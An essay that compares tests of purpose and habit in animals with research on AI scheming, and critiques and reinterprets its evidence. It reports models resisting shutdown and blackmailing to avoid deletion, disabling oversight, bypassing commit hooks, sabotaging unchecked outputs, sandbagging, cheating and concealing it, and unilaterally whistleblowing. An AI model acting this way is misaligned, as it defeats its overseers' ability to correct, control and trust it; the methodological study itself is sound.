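In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend a standard they proposed in 1990 for answering that second question. They hold that an animal's act warrants an intentional explanation only if experiments show that it depends on both a belief about what the act causes and a desire for that result. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* expresses the same idea in terms of choice, where subjects choose an act because they think it leads to an outcome they want at that moment.

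If a rat presses a lever because it wants food and believes that pressing produces it, changing either the desire or the belief should change how much it presses. An experimenter can remove the desire by making the food worthless to the rat, and weaken the belief by breaking the link between pressing and food.

Both experiments leave the lever and the box unchanged, so a habit triggered by the lever and box should continue. Rerunning the test-file example with its two tests already passing would change the cues, so a habit might not continue. An AI agent that met the standard set by the animal experiments would have intended its exploit, whether or not it knew that anyone would object.

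### Making the food worthless

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested whether rats press a lever because they want the food it earns. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them a second kind that did not depend on pressing. They then taught some of the rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an aversion to the free food. Finally, they gave all the rats the lever again but delivered no food. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others.

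The control rats had also been ill and had acquired an aversion to the second food, so illness alone could not explain why the other rats pressed less. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The difference in pressing therefore depended on which food the rat had come to dislike.

Withholding the food during the test was just as important. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, explains that the rat never gets the disliked food by pressing, so it cannot learn from new experience that pressing now turns out badly. To press less, it has to combine what it learned earlier about the lever with what it learned separately about the food. If food had merely "stamped in" pressing, as Thorndike thought success did with his cats' actions, the rat would have kept pressing at first, because the stamping in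 had already happened.

Researchers can also devalue a reward without illness, by letting animals have their fill of it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice drank freely for 45 minutes before the test. On one day the drink had the flavour they had earned by pressing, and on another a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned than after filling up on the other. Each mouse took part in both conditions, and the amounts they drank did not differ, so general fullness cannot account for the result.

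### Breaking the link

To test the belief, experimenters can start giving the animal free food. Suppose that in any second, a press produces a pellet with probability 0.05 and not pressing produces nothing. The difference that pressing makes is

*P(food if the rat presses) − P(food if it does not) = 0.05 − 0 = 0.05*

The experimenter then also delivers pellets with probability 0.05 in the seconds without a press. Food follows a press as often as before, but the difference between the two probabilities is now 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, so the rat gains nothing by pressing. According to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, animals in a typical experiment of this kind become less likely to press. This suggests that they had learned how much pressing contributed and updated that knowledge when the contribution changed.

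Free food could also reduce pressing by making the rat less hungry. Experimenters can check this by training the rat to perform two actions that earn different foods, then giving away only one of the foods. Reduced hunger alone should make the rat perform both actions less, but a rat that has learned which food each action earns should mainly cut back on the one whose food is now free.

A stronger version of the test reverses the link, so that the act prevents the result. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put 40 hungry chicks one at a time in an alley with a food cup that moved whenever they did. For half the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. If such a chick walked 10 centimetres towards the cup, the cup retreated 20, so the chick could reach it only by backing away and letting it catch up. For the other chicks, the cup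 moved only half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking further than usual.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup. In the reversed alley, chicks succeeded on 35% of trials when only the cup moved and on 22% when their visible surroundings moved with it. The other chicks succeeded on 99% and 94% of trials in the same two conditions. When Hershberger switched the machinery off, every group succeeded at least 96% of the time, so the chicks in the reversed alley had failed because they kept chasing the cup away, not because they were too weak or frightened to walk to it.

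This is evidence that the chicks' approach was not based on a belief about its effects, and weaker evidence that they had no goal. Hershberger thought that a chick aims to see the cup close by, and that it walks forward automatically to achieve this and cannot change its method.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that a success rate of about 30% might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson replied with records of a pigeon that had learned to peck at a small visual signal because food followed it. When pecking began to cancel the food, the pigeon gradually stopped. Food then followed the signal again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It completed this cycle twice in 40 trials. An animal with a belief about the effect of pecking should have learned from the trials in which it held back and got food, but those trials started the pigeon pecking again.

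The reply is convincing for the pigeon but less so for the chicks, many of which seldom reached the cup and so had few successes to learn from.

Allen and Bekoff also thought the standard took too little account of an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson answered that natural surroundings are a poor place to test for purpose. Evolution has fitted animals to them, so an act with no belief or desire behind it will usually look sensible there. An experimenter can tell such an act from a purposeful one only by changing what the act leads to. By the same reasoning, an agent's ordinary successes on programming tasks are weak evidence that it predicts the effects of its actions.

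### How long training changes the result

The same lever press can be goal-directed at first and a habit later. Bouton reports that after about 360 rewarded presses in one common procedure, rats keep pressing the lever even when experimenters have given them an aversion to the food, so that they would refuse it if offered.

The number of repetitions alone does not determine whether an action becomes a habit. In another procedure, Bouton's group rewarded pressing only during a 30-second tone. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, devaluing the food still made the rats press less. About half of the tones had passed without any reward. When every tone brought at least one pellet, with the total number of rewards kept the same, the rats formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes fully predictable. Habits can also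 be reversed, for instance by an unexpected reward or a move to a different place.

Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) point out in *Hierarchical Action Control* that heavily trained animals stop performing an act about as quickly as lightly trained ones if it delivers the disliked food during the test. The test can therefore reveal a habit only if the experimenter withholds the food.

Experiments on people have mostly failed to reproduce the effect of long training. In one that did reproduce it, people pressed keys for two snacks and then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of practice cut back on pressing for that snack, but those with three days did not. Three later studies did not replicate this, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to produce habits by experiment. Breaking the link between pressing and reward also failed to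 show the effect. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, people with three days of training adjusted as much as people with less when pressing began to reduce their chance of a reward. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* notes that the effect is not entirely reliable in animals either.

Some people in the replications kept pressing for the snack they were full of, even after one day. Other researchers took this as a sign that the task produced habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They ran a similar experiment with 107 students in which the devalued result was a loss of money. The length of training again made no difference, and far fewer people kept pressing.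 Those who did were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions about the loss. An action that looks like a habit can therefore be purposeful if the experimenter has not really removed the reason for it.

Experimenters can misread animals in the same way. Heyes and Dickinson explain that thirst changes how much rats press for a sugar solution if the rats have previously drunk it while thirsty. Without that experience, making a rat thirsty does not change what the solution is worth to it. A researcher who expected thirsty rats to value the solution differently from hungry ones could therefore wrongly conclude from unchanged pressing that the rats were acting from habit.

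Failing a test for purpose does not establish habit, because an animal might also fail if it was confused, had forgotten what the lever did, or could not combine what it knew with what it wanted. Habit needs its own test. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, trained rats to make one response to one signal and a different response to another, with the same food for both. When the food lost its value, the rats' responses did not decline, and they still made each response to its own signal. Wanting the food could not explain which response they made, because both responses earned it, so the pattern is positive evidence that the signals controlled their behavior.

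Habit and purpose may also both contribute to a single act. Balleine and Dezfouli describe rats that learned two acts in strict alternation, the first for one food and the second for another. The researchers stopped rewarding both acts until the rats gave them up, then gave the rats a piece of the first food. If the food had reminded the rats how to get it, they should have returned to the first act. Instead, they performed the second, which had always followed that food in training. Devaluing the first food made no difference, but in further experiments, devaluing the food that the selected act would earn made rats perform it less vigorously. It seems that the learned sequence led the rats to select the act, and the expected result affected whether they carried it out.

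### Changing how the problem looks

Transfer tests change a problem's appearance but keep its structure. In a trap-tube task, an animal must get food out of a transparent tube without letting it fall into a hole. The animal could succeed by learning that food falls through gaps, or by learning to push away from a particular visible mark. An experimenter can tell these two explanations apart by building a second apparatus in which the hole looks different, or by turning the tube over so that the hole is on top and the food can no longer fall into it.

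An animal that avoids the trap in both devices has probably learned something more general than a response to the original mark. The upside-down tube is harder to interpret, because an animal that keeps avoiding the harmless hole may not understand falling, but it also loses nothing by being careful.

Descartes used a similar idea to deny that animals can reason. He argued that an agent with reason can apply a general principle in all kinds of situations, and that animals do not do this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* cites honeybees as a counterexample. Researchers trained one group of bees to fly down the corridor whose colour matched the room they had just entered, and another group to choose the corridor that did not match. They then replaced the colours with smells. Without further training, the first group chose the matching smell and the second group chose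 the one that did not match.

The second task had no colours, so the bees could not have been responding only to particular colours. They had learned to choose the corridor that matched the room. This could still be a habit, triggered by the abstract relation of matching, rather than a choice made for what it would bring them. To tell which it was, an experimenter would have to devalue whatever the bees were flying towards.

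A failure to transfer is also ambiguous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view of intelligence on which an animal has separate mechanisms for different kinds of problem. Such an animal might reason well about food but fail at a problem of the same form about predators.

### What a rival can see

These experiments all test what an animal believes about its own actions. If we say an AI agent knew its developers would object, we are ascribing to it a belief about someone else's mind, which is much harder to test. The longest debate about such a test is over chimpanzees competing for food.

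Subordinate chimpanzees normally leave food to a dominant one. Brian Hare and colleagues (2000) placed two pieces of food between a subordinate and a dominant, one of them visible only to the subordinate. Subordinates often got the hidden piece, whereas dominants took almost everything in plain view. A subordinate might have been watching which way the dominant moved and going the other way. To rule this out, the researchers gave subordinates a short head start in some experiments, so that they had to choose before the dominant came in. The subordinates still tended to choose the piece that the dominant could not see.

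The researchers concluded that chimpanzees know what others can and cannot see. The objection that Povinelli and Vonk raise to such conclusions applies here as follows:

- To judge that a dominant sees a piece of food, the subordinate must first notice visible facts, such as where the dominant is facing and whether anything stands in between.
- The subordinate must also know that dominants go for food when those visible facts hold.
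- These two pieces of knowledge are already enough to make it choose the hidden food.

The thought "he can see it" therefore adds nothing to the prediction. Karin-D'Arcy makes a related point about a person at dinner. An observer can recognise that she is eating only by first noticing details such as her rate of biting and the food left on her plate, even though it seems simpler to predict her next bite from the fact that she is eating than from those details.

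Suppose both accounts predict that the animal will choose the hidden food on 80% of trials. Each such choice then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.8 = 1, and so does a run of a thousand such choices. Povinelli and Vonk therefore thought that more experiments of the same kind would not help, and called for a new kind.

Call and Tomasello (2008) reply that an animal with only a rule about behaviour can predict what others will do only in situations very like those it has met, whereas an animal that grasps what another is trying to do can also predict behaviour in new ones. But a broad enough rule about lines of sight would cover many new situations too. Call (2001) had earlier taken a middle position. He thought chimpanzees know more about seeing than a list of cues would explain, and can abstract from what they know to solve new problems, but that this need not involve understanding mental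 states.

A better reply is to design a test for which the accounts predict different results. Suppose an ape tries on two pairs of goggles that look alike except for the colour of their rims. It can see through the red pair but not the blue pair. It has never watched anyone else wear them, so it can't have learned a rule about how wearers of blue rims act. If it then takes food in front of a competitor wearing the blue pair but holds back in front of one wearing the red pair, it is apparently using its own experience of not seeing to predict someone else's behaviour.

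Fumihiro Kano and colleagues used this logic in 2019 with a barrier instead of goggles. Great apes first learned by experience that the barrier was either opaque or see-through, although it looked the same from a distance. They then watched someone move an object while another person was behind the barrier. The gaze of apes that had learned the barrier was opaque suggested that they expected the person behind it to search in the wrong place.

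A sceptic could still argue that the ape may have learned that it cannot act on things beyond such a barrier, and may expect the same of others without thinking about what they see. But even then, the ape would be applying a lesson about itself to another individual, which goes beyond the original rule about visible behaviour. The next experiment would have to test whether the ape expects others to be unable to see past the barrier or only unable to act on things beyond it.

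### Combining the tests

Single tests leave gaps of this kind even for a lever press. Besides habit and purpose, a press or peck can be a Pavlovian reflex, a response to a signal that has come to predict food, like the pigeon's pecking. Such reflexes often weaken when the food loses its value, so an experimenter who ran only the devaluation test could mistake one for a purposeful act. Balleine and Dezfouli describe how the explanations differ across both tests:

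| | The food loses its value | The act no longer affects the food |
|---|---|---|
| Purposeful act | The animal does it less | The animal does it less |
| Habit | No change | No change |
| Pavlovian reflex | The animal often does it less | No change |

Buckner recommends a similar approach to the dispute over animals' understanding of minds. He thinks both sides should replace pass-fail tests with predictions from precise models of each ability, and look at what a species can do across a range of problems. Some errors are also informative. A subordinate that flees at weak signs of anger will often flee for nothing, but these false alarms don't prove that it represents anger badly. Fleeing so readily may be a sensible policy if overlooking real anger could get it killed.

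A single lever press or a single edit to a test file is compatible with every row of the table. The evidence comes from whether the behaviour changes when an experimenter changes the value of the result, the effect of the act or the look of the problem, and stays the same when the experimenter changes something irrelevant. If a rat presses less once it dislikes the food or can get it without pressing, but presses as much as before after learning to dislike a different food, the most plausible explanation is that it was pressing to get the food.

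## Do studies of AI scheming repeat the mistakes of ape-language research?

In the 1960s and 1970s, several psychologists tried to teach apes a human language. They collected striking examples but ran few comparisons that could have ruled out simpler explanations. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI scheming was making the same mistakes, and that its methods were too weak to support a strong claim that AI systems can scheme or that they can't.

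### Washoe and Nim

Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee, Washoe, and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", apparently combining two words to name something new. Francine Patterson, who taught signs to a gorilla, declared in 1978 that language was "no longer the exclusive domain of man".

The psychologist Herbert Terrace ran a similar project with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (Terrace, Petitto and colleagues, 1979) analysed more than 19,000 combinations of signs that Nim's teachers had recorded. The combinations seemed to follow rules. For example, Nim put a verb before "me" or "Nim" about five times as often as after them. This might have reflected a preference for some signs in first place and others in second, but those preferences did not predict how often he used each pair.

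Terrace wrote a paper claiming that Nim could make sentences, then withdrew it after watching slow-motion videotapes. In *Why Chimpanzees Can't Learn Language*, Terrace recalls that the tapes showed teachers had prompted most of the signs. In one series of photographs, Nim signs "me hug cat", but his teacher was signing "you" during his "me" and "who?" during his "cat". When Nim signed directly after a teacher, 39% of the time he only repeated some or all of the teacher's signs. Such repetition made up 18% of children's utterances at a comparable stage, and 2% once they were more advanced. Neither the teachers nor the expert observers had noticed the prompting, just as Clever Hans's questioners had not noticed their own cues.

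Nim's longest combination had 16 signs. It began "give orange me give eat orange me eat orange" and went on in the same way, adding signs but no information. When Washoe signed "water bird", she may have been naming the water and then the bird, because her teachers had often asked her "what that?" in front of birds and water. To tell whether she was instead describing the bird, researchers would need to know whether she regularly put describing words before nouns. With two minor exceptions, the Gardners had not reported the order of her signs.

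Terrace concluded that Nim signed to get rewards, by copying his teacher or adding "wildcard" signs such as "hug" that often worked. Here a search explanation beats a richer one, because Nim could get his orange without any grammar by producing signs until something worked. But the tapes refuted only the claim that Nim produced sentences. He may still have signed because he wanted the orange and expected signing to produce it. Finding out would have required something like the devaluation test for rats.

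Some researchers think Terrace went too far when he later concluded that apes cannot learn even words. *Words matter*, a review of the chimpanzee projects, describes evidence that some apes did understand words. Double-blind tests had also shown that Washoe knew what individual signs meant. A critic quoted in The New York Review of Books blames Nim's training, arguing that children absorb language from people who use it around them.

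### The four criticisms

Summerfield and colleagues criticise scheming research for relying on anecdotes, lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having weak theory, and using mentalistic language that the results don't justify. They add that not every criticism applies to every study.

Their example of an anecdote comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The model reportedly pretended to be blind to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out). People who retold the story often left out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser, because GPT-4 could not. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how strongly the researcher hinted at the lie.

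As an example of missing hypotheses and controls, Summerfield and colleagues discuss a 2025 study in which Bondarenko and colleagues had models play chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%. Summerfield and colleagues accept the conclusion about o3, but the study's definition of a hack also covered moves that were merely unexpected, on the reasoning that a model might make one to confuse its opponent. Weak players also make unexpected moves, so counting them as hacks assumes the intention the study was meant to detect. As a control, Bondarenko and colleagues could have counted such moves in games against an opponent that moves at random and so can't be confused.

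A study can also have a control condition that does not test its main claim. In research on "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, models gave more wrong answers about hazardous topics when prompted to do so than when prompted to answer correctly. This comparison shows that the models could have done better, but it does not rule out that they were just following instructions, which would be much less worrying.

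The complaint about theory applies to studies such as one by Meinke and colleagues, in which the researchers told models to pursue a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and added that "nothing else matters". The models then learned that their developers wanted something else and that they could disable an oversight mechanism. Some did so, and the researchers called it scheming. But a model that disables the mechanism may only be obeying its first instruction. Unless a theory specifies how models weigh an explicit instruction against what they discover later, the same act can count as scheming or as obedience.

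Summerfield and colleagues' objection to mentalistic language is clearest in their response to a study by Needham and colleagues, who showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. The models did better than chance, and Needham and colleagues wrote in their title that models "often know when they are being evaluated". Summerfield and colleagues reply that an image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. By the same reasoning, someone who claims that an agent exploited a task because it knew it was in a test needs evidence that the agent concluded this about its own situation and acted on it.

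### The same conflict in a harmless story

Many scheming scenarios give the model two conflicting instructions, such as to solve as many problems as possible and to shut down when asked. If the model sometimes keeps solving problems, researchers may report that it avoids shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues imagine telling a model to recommend dessert A while informing it that dessert B is better. If it sometimes recommended A and sometimes B, the result would be of the same kind, but nobody would call it an existential risk.

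Suppose researchers ran both versions 500 times, and the model went against the shutdown instruction in 20% of runs and the dessert instruction in 19%. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, so the results would give no reason to think that the prospect of shutdown affected the model's behavior. A conflict between instructions would be enough to explain both rates. If the dessert figure were 2% instead, something about the shutdown story would be raising the shutdown figure. That could be a preference for staying switched on, or a habit of continuing familiar stories about machines that resist their makers. A third version, in which the agent has to let someone shut down an unrelated program, would help to distinguish these explanations.

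The agent has to do similar work in both stories. Recommending a dessert takes one sentence, while blocking a shutdown may take several commands, so a fair comparison might require the agent to edit a file to change the recommended dessert. Equal rates in the two stories would not mean the agent is safe, since an agent that ignores a shutdown command because it is confused still keeps running.

### When one example is enough

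Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who worked on several of the criticised studies, agreed with much of this but replied that the need for controls depends on what a study is for. Controls are essential for measuring how likely a model is to misbehave, because it is easy to instruct a model to do almost anything. A single demonstration can be enough to show that a model is capable of an elaborate scheme, as long as chance could not have produced it. One violation is also enough in red-teaming, where testers deliberately try to make a model break its rules, because it refutes the claim that the model always follows them.

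Hubinger puts Anthropic's blackmail study in the red-teaming group. Summerfield and colleagues objected that the scenario left the model few ways to reach its goal other than blackmail, and Hubinger answered that Anthropic had presented the study as a stress test from the start.

His reply is sound, but it defends a narrow claim. Suppose testers try 5,000 scenarios and the model blackmails someone in one of them. They have shown that the model can blackmail someone, but they still don't know how often it would do so in ordinary use, or why it did so here. They also need a clear violation, such as rewriting the chess board when the rules forbid it, rather than just a strange move.

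Summerfield and colleagues compare the problem to judging a tennis player who calls an opponent's good serve out. One wrong call may be a mistake, and only repeated wrong calls would suggest cheating.

Some researchers would answer that the possible harm is too large to wait for a pattern, because a single case of an agent evading oversight proves that it can happen, and developers may have little time to respond. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) accept in *Position*, a paper on standards of evidence in this field, that weak evidence can justify monitoring and further tests, but not calling the matter settled. Suppose a precaution costs $10,000 and would prevent a $10 million loss if an agent is scheming. It is worth taking if the chance of scheming is above 1 in 1,000. A developer who puts the chance at 1 in 500 should take the precaution, while still reporting that the agent is probably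 not scheming.

Hubinger rejected the criticism of mentalistic language by Summerfield and colleagues, who had compared models to actors and argued that an actor who plays a gangster does not acquire a gangster's desires. Hubinger thinks the comparison supports him, because if a model plays a character, researchers can describe that character's beliefs and desires. For users, that character is usually the default assistant. He is right that such descriptions can be accurate, though researchers still have to show that they are. Some mentalistic language is also unavoidable, since nobody can define a lie without mentioning what the liar believes.

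### What later studies have fixed

The criticism about anecdotes applies much less to the best work of 2026. For *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 scenarios. They published their research questions in advance and independently varied 12 features of the scenarios, such as the date and whether the AI faced replacement. They also used the word "unsanctioned" instead of "misaligned", which implies that the model's values differ from ours.

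Large samples don't prevent an error called circular analysis. Researchers often adjust a scenario until a model misbehaves, then remove one feature and attribute any drop in misbehaviour to that feature. Suppose that a model blackmails someone in 2% of runs whatever the scenario says, and that researchers try 50 versions of a threatening scenario, with 20 runs each. There is a 95% chance that at least one version will produce blackmail in two or more runs, a rate of at least 10%. If they pick that version, delete the threat and run it again, they should expect the rate to fall to about 2%, even though the threat had no effect. Järviniemi's team reduced this problem by testing their adjustments on randomly chosen combinations of features and models.

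Other new studies are more exposed to it. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) varied the features of 400 scenarios and found that giving an agent an explicit long-term goal, such as self-preservation, increased scheming the most. But they had kept only scenarios in which at least one model schemed when given such a goal and a hint to pursue it, so this selection may explain part of the increase. An agent that pursues a goal from its prompt is also partly following instructions. Ruan's team allow for this by treating runs with explicit goals as tests of capability, and only runs without goals or hints as tests of propensity.

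Control conditions have improved too, though unevenly. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) includes a control similar to the dessert control. A model working as an email assistant decides which messages its user should read. One message is from a colleague, who recommends either a better email assistant or, in the control version, a better assistant for the messaging program Slack. A model that regards all such recommendations as clutter would hide both, so the researchers count only how much more often it hides the message about its own replacement. They use a similar comparison to test whether a model withholds its rating link from hostile customers. In their other six settings, they count exploits without a matched version for comparison.

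Several studies have found that models trained on narrow sets of harmful examples then give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Gupta and colleagues ran a harmless version of this experiment, training a small model on unpopular aesthetic tastes, and about 6% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. A similar rate after training on harmful examples might therefore come from the unusual training rather than the harm. They also re-scored one set of answers with different AI judges and cut-offs. The share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, and a precise percentage that depends this much on the scoring can be as misleading as an anecdote.

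*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) avoids artificial scenarios by using more than 183,000 transcripts that people posted on X. It identifies 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. These incidents show what agents do outside laboratories, but the method brings back the problem of anecdotes. Just as people told Romanes about their cleverest cats, they post the conversations that alarm them.

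Theory has improved least. Järviniemi and colleagues varied whether the unsanctioned act could achieve its apparent purpose, much as experimenters break the link between a lever and food. This made little difference to how often models acted, which is some evidence that they were not acting to achieve that purpose. But the scenarios conveyed this information subtly, and the researchers did not know whether the models had taken it in. They also acknowledge having no explicit account of what the models believed or were trying to bring about. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026) tests a more specific hypothesis, that a model reached a false conclusion through "motivated reasoning". Without an account of the agent's beliefs, researchers can measure whether a change in the scenario affects its behaviour and still disagree about whether it intended the result.

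## What do controlled tests show about why AI agents exploit?

Varying one feature of a scenario can show that the feature affects an agent's behaviour without showing what the agent was trying to do. Researchers in model forensics therefore start from a list of possible motives. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues built environments in which models did something troubling that nobody had asked for. They first read the model's chain of thought in many runs and noted every motive that might explain the behaviour. They then changed the prompt or environment in a way that would affect the behaviour differently depending on the motive, and ran the task again.

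In one environment, a model takes an arithmetic test and finds a document stating that if it scores above 50%, its developers will make it unlearn its skills instead of deploying it. DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs. This could have been self-preservation or confusion about the task, since R1 repeatedly considered in its reasoning whether the user wanted it to fail. The researchers then made it clearer that the user was not asking for a low score, but left the threat in place. This change should have stopped the low scores if the model was confused, but not if it was protecting itself. R1's rate fell to 4.2%, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6% to zero. When the researchers reversed the threat, so that a low score led to unlearning, R1 scored low in only about 1% of runs, which shows that it could do the arithmetic.

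*Model Incrimination* relies on agreement between experiments, which is much stronger evidence if the experiments do not share a flaw. Suppose each test has a 20% chance of supporting the wrong motive. If the tests' flaws are unrelated, the chance that three tests are all wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If all three fail for the same reason, such as the model detecting that it is being tested, the chance stays at 20%. Three variations on one prompt may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

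### Why Kimi took the shortcut

The verdict on Kimi K2 Thinking, which bypassed a block on its commits in 13% of runs, rests on the same two steps. The block came from a hook, a script that runs before each commit and here checked the library's types. Kimi's output included complaints about the amount of work and rationalisations such as "My approach is more proper than the user's", as if it thought the errors were better left alone.

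*If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Kimi's rate of shortcuts fell smoothly as the investigators reduced the number of errors. This fits avoidance of work better than a belief that the errors should stay. The test resembles giving a rat free food so that it gains less by pressing a lever. A fixed habit also explains a smooth decline less well than it would explain a single drop. However, outsiders don't know whether Kimi's training had taught it to give up on long lists of errors, whereas an experimenter knows what a laboratory rat has practised.

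Kimi's third-person advice was never to leave the errors, which also counts against that belief. Researchers can ask a model for such advice, which Morgan could not do with his dog. But the answer is informative only if the model draws on the same knowledge when it advises as when it acts, and there is reason to doubt that. In a number-guessing task, Kimi often cheated by reading the file that held the answer. When Singh and colleagues asked Kimi afterwards whether this had been legitimate, it said yes in about 80% of cases, but it never said yes when they asked about the same conduct in the third person.

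One test of whether Kimi knew that the developer would object to a shortcut let it choose between a narrow and a broad review of its work. Kimi showed no preference for the narrow review after taking a shortcut. In the closest animal experiment, subordinate chimpanzees preferred food that a dominant chimpanzee could not see.

A null result of this kind is weak evidence that a model did not know the developer would object. Kimi might have known but recognised the test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to cover it up. Suppose a model that knew had a 50% chance of showing the pattern, and a model that did not know had no chance. A null result would then be half as likely if Kimi knew as if it did not, so an investigator who began at even odds would still put the probability that Kimi knew at one third. The investigators were therefore right to treat only the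 preference for less effort as established, and to leave open whether Kimi was misaligned.

They also recommend giving little weight to a failed prediction unless a positive control shows that the test can succeed. A later study, in the post *why do models task game*, came close to providing one. It gave a similar choice to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that had also bypassed a hook. The model almost always chose the review that would miss its cheat, but always chose the thorough one in a control case where it had repaired the errors. The test can therefore detect concealment in some models. This makes Kimi's null result a little more informative, though Kimi may still have misread the question.

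### When an agent has several reasons

Changing one factor at a time can make an important motive look unimportant. Singh and colleagues found this with whistleblowing, which isn't an exploit but raises the same problem. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment in a company. A legal review in the company's files showed that a security agency in Myanmar was using the company's product to watch an ethnic minority. The model blew the whistle in 65% of runs, for instance by adding its concerns to the email. It never did so when the researchers replaced the surveillance with mundane content.

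Removing only the ethically troubling content cut the rate from 65% to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. This suggests that ethics mattered most, but it explains little about the remaining 35%. When the researchers removed several concerns together, the rate fell to about 3%. The model had other reasons to speak up, and some of them were enough without the ethical one.

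The effect of moving the company's client from Myanmar to Sweden depended on what else was in the files:

| Other reasons to blow the whistle | Myanmar | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| All present | 65% | 59% |
| Several removed | 18% | 13% |
| Several removed, along with the hint that investors had been misled | 19% | 3% |

On its own, the country made a difference of six percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. The difference was 16 points once the model could no longer use misleading investors as a reason. When either of two reasons is enough for an act, removing only one does not prevent it.

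Animal experiments face the same difficulty. If a lever gave a hungry, thirsty rat both food and water, the rat might press it almost as often after the food was made worthless, because it still wanted the water. An experimenter could mistake this for a habit. Similarly, an agent might edit a test file both because it wants to pass and because it believes the test is wrong. Telling it that the scorer will ignore the test removes only the first reason. If it still edits the file, the investigator should remove the second reason before calling the edit a habit.

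The researchers also kept the surveillance the same and changed who would receive the email. The model blew the whistle in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board and 65% when writing to investors, but only 29% when writing to a reporter and 11% when writing to landlords. It looks more as if the model was warning people who might lose money, since a general objection to surveillance would not produce this pattern. Changing the legal review alone would not have revealed this.

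### Shutdown and blackmail

Two of the best-known examples of apparent self-preservation look weaker after follow-up experiments. In one experiment, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that models solving maths problems stopped resisting shutdown once the prompt gave the shutdown instruction priority.

This shows that the models were mainly unsure which instruction to follow. They may also have had a preference for staying on that was too weak to override a clear order, but that would call for a much milder response than the original reports suggested.

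The blackmail result is harder to interpret. In a scenario where Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion, it blackmailed someone in 86% of runs. The prompt had told it to consider what its situation implied for "your ability to continue pursuing your goals". *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recounts that the rate fell to 18% when Hopman and colleagues removed that instruction. Clever Hans's accuracy also fell sharply when Pfungst hid the questioner from him, but Hans then gave almost no correct answers, so little was left to explain. The 18% blackmail rate still needs an explanation.

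The instruction could have given the model a concern for survival or drawn its attention to one it already had. Removing the instruction would lower the rate in either case, so we can't tell from this experiment which happened. More directly, Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it blackmailed, which suggests that something else drove most of the behaviour. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but it still finds harmful behaviour in other simulated deployments.

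### Evidence that some exploits are strategic

Other experiments have strengthened the goal-directed explanation. *Model Incrimination* reports that frontier models hack strategically and weaker ones do not. If so, a frontier model should hack less often when it doesn't need the hack or when the hack won't work.

The number-guessing task tested whether a model cheats more when it can't count on winning honestly. The model had 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024, and the replies of "higher" or "lower" were wrong 30% of the time. Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in 76.8% of runs. When the replies were reliable, so that a player could always find the number by halving the range, it cheated in only 8.1%. The more capable Kimi K2.5 cheated in just 6% of runs with the unreliable replies, which suggests that being able to act strategically is not enough to make a model cheat.

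To test whether an exploit depends on its chance of success, *why do models task game* gave DeepSeek v4 Pro a slow web dashboard. The model had to make the charts appear in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked. If it succeeded, it was to mark its proposed change as ready, and an automated system would then accept it. If it failed, it was to undo its work. The automated test for speed and appearance was temporarily switched off.

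In one run, the model reached 143 milliseconds by spoiling the colours, noted that nothing would check them, and marked the change as ready. The researchers restarted this run many times from just before that decision. When they added a notice that the test was back on, the model stopped cheating. When the notice said that the test was still off, the model cheated nearly as often as it had without any notice. The reminder that a test existed therefore could not explain why the cheating stopped.

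This resembles the devaluation experiment with rats. The rats pressed less before they could learn from pressing that it now brought them something they disliked. DeepSeek likewise gave up its exploit before the test had rejected it, apparently by combining what it had just read about the test with what it knew about its own work. But all the restarts shared the history of one unusual run, and the model had cheated this way in only 2 of 77 complete runs. Its training might also have taught it to behave well whenever it reads that someone is checking.

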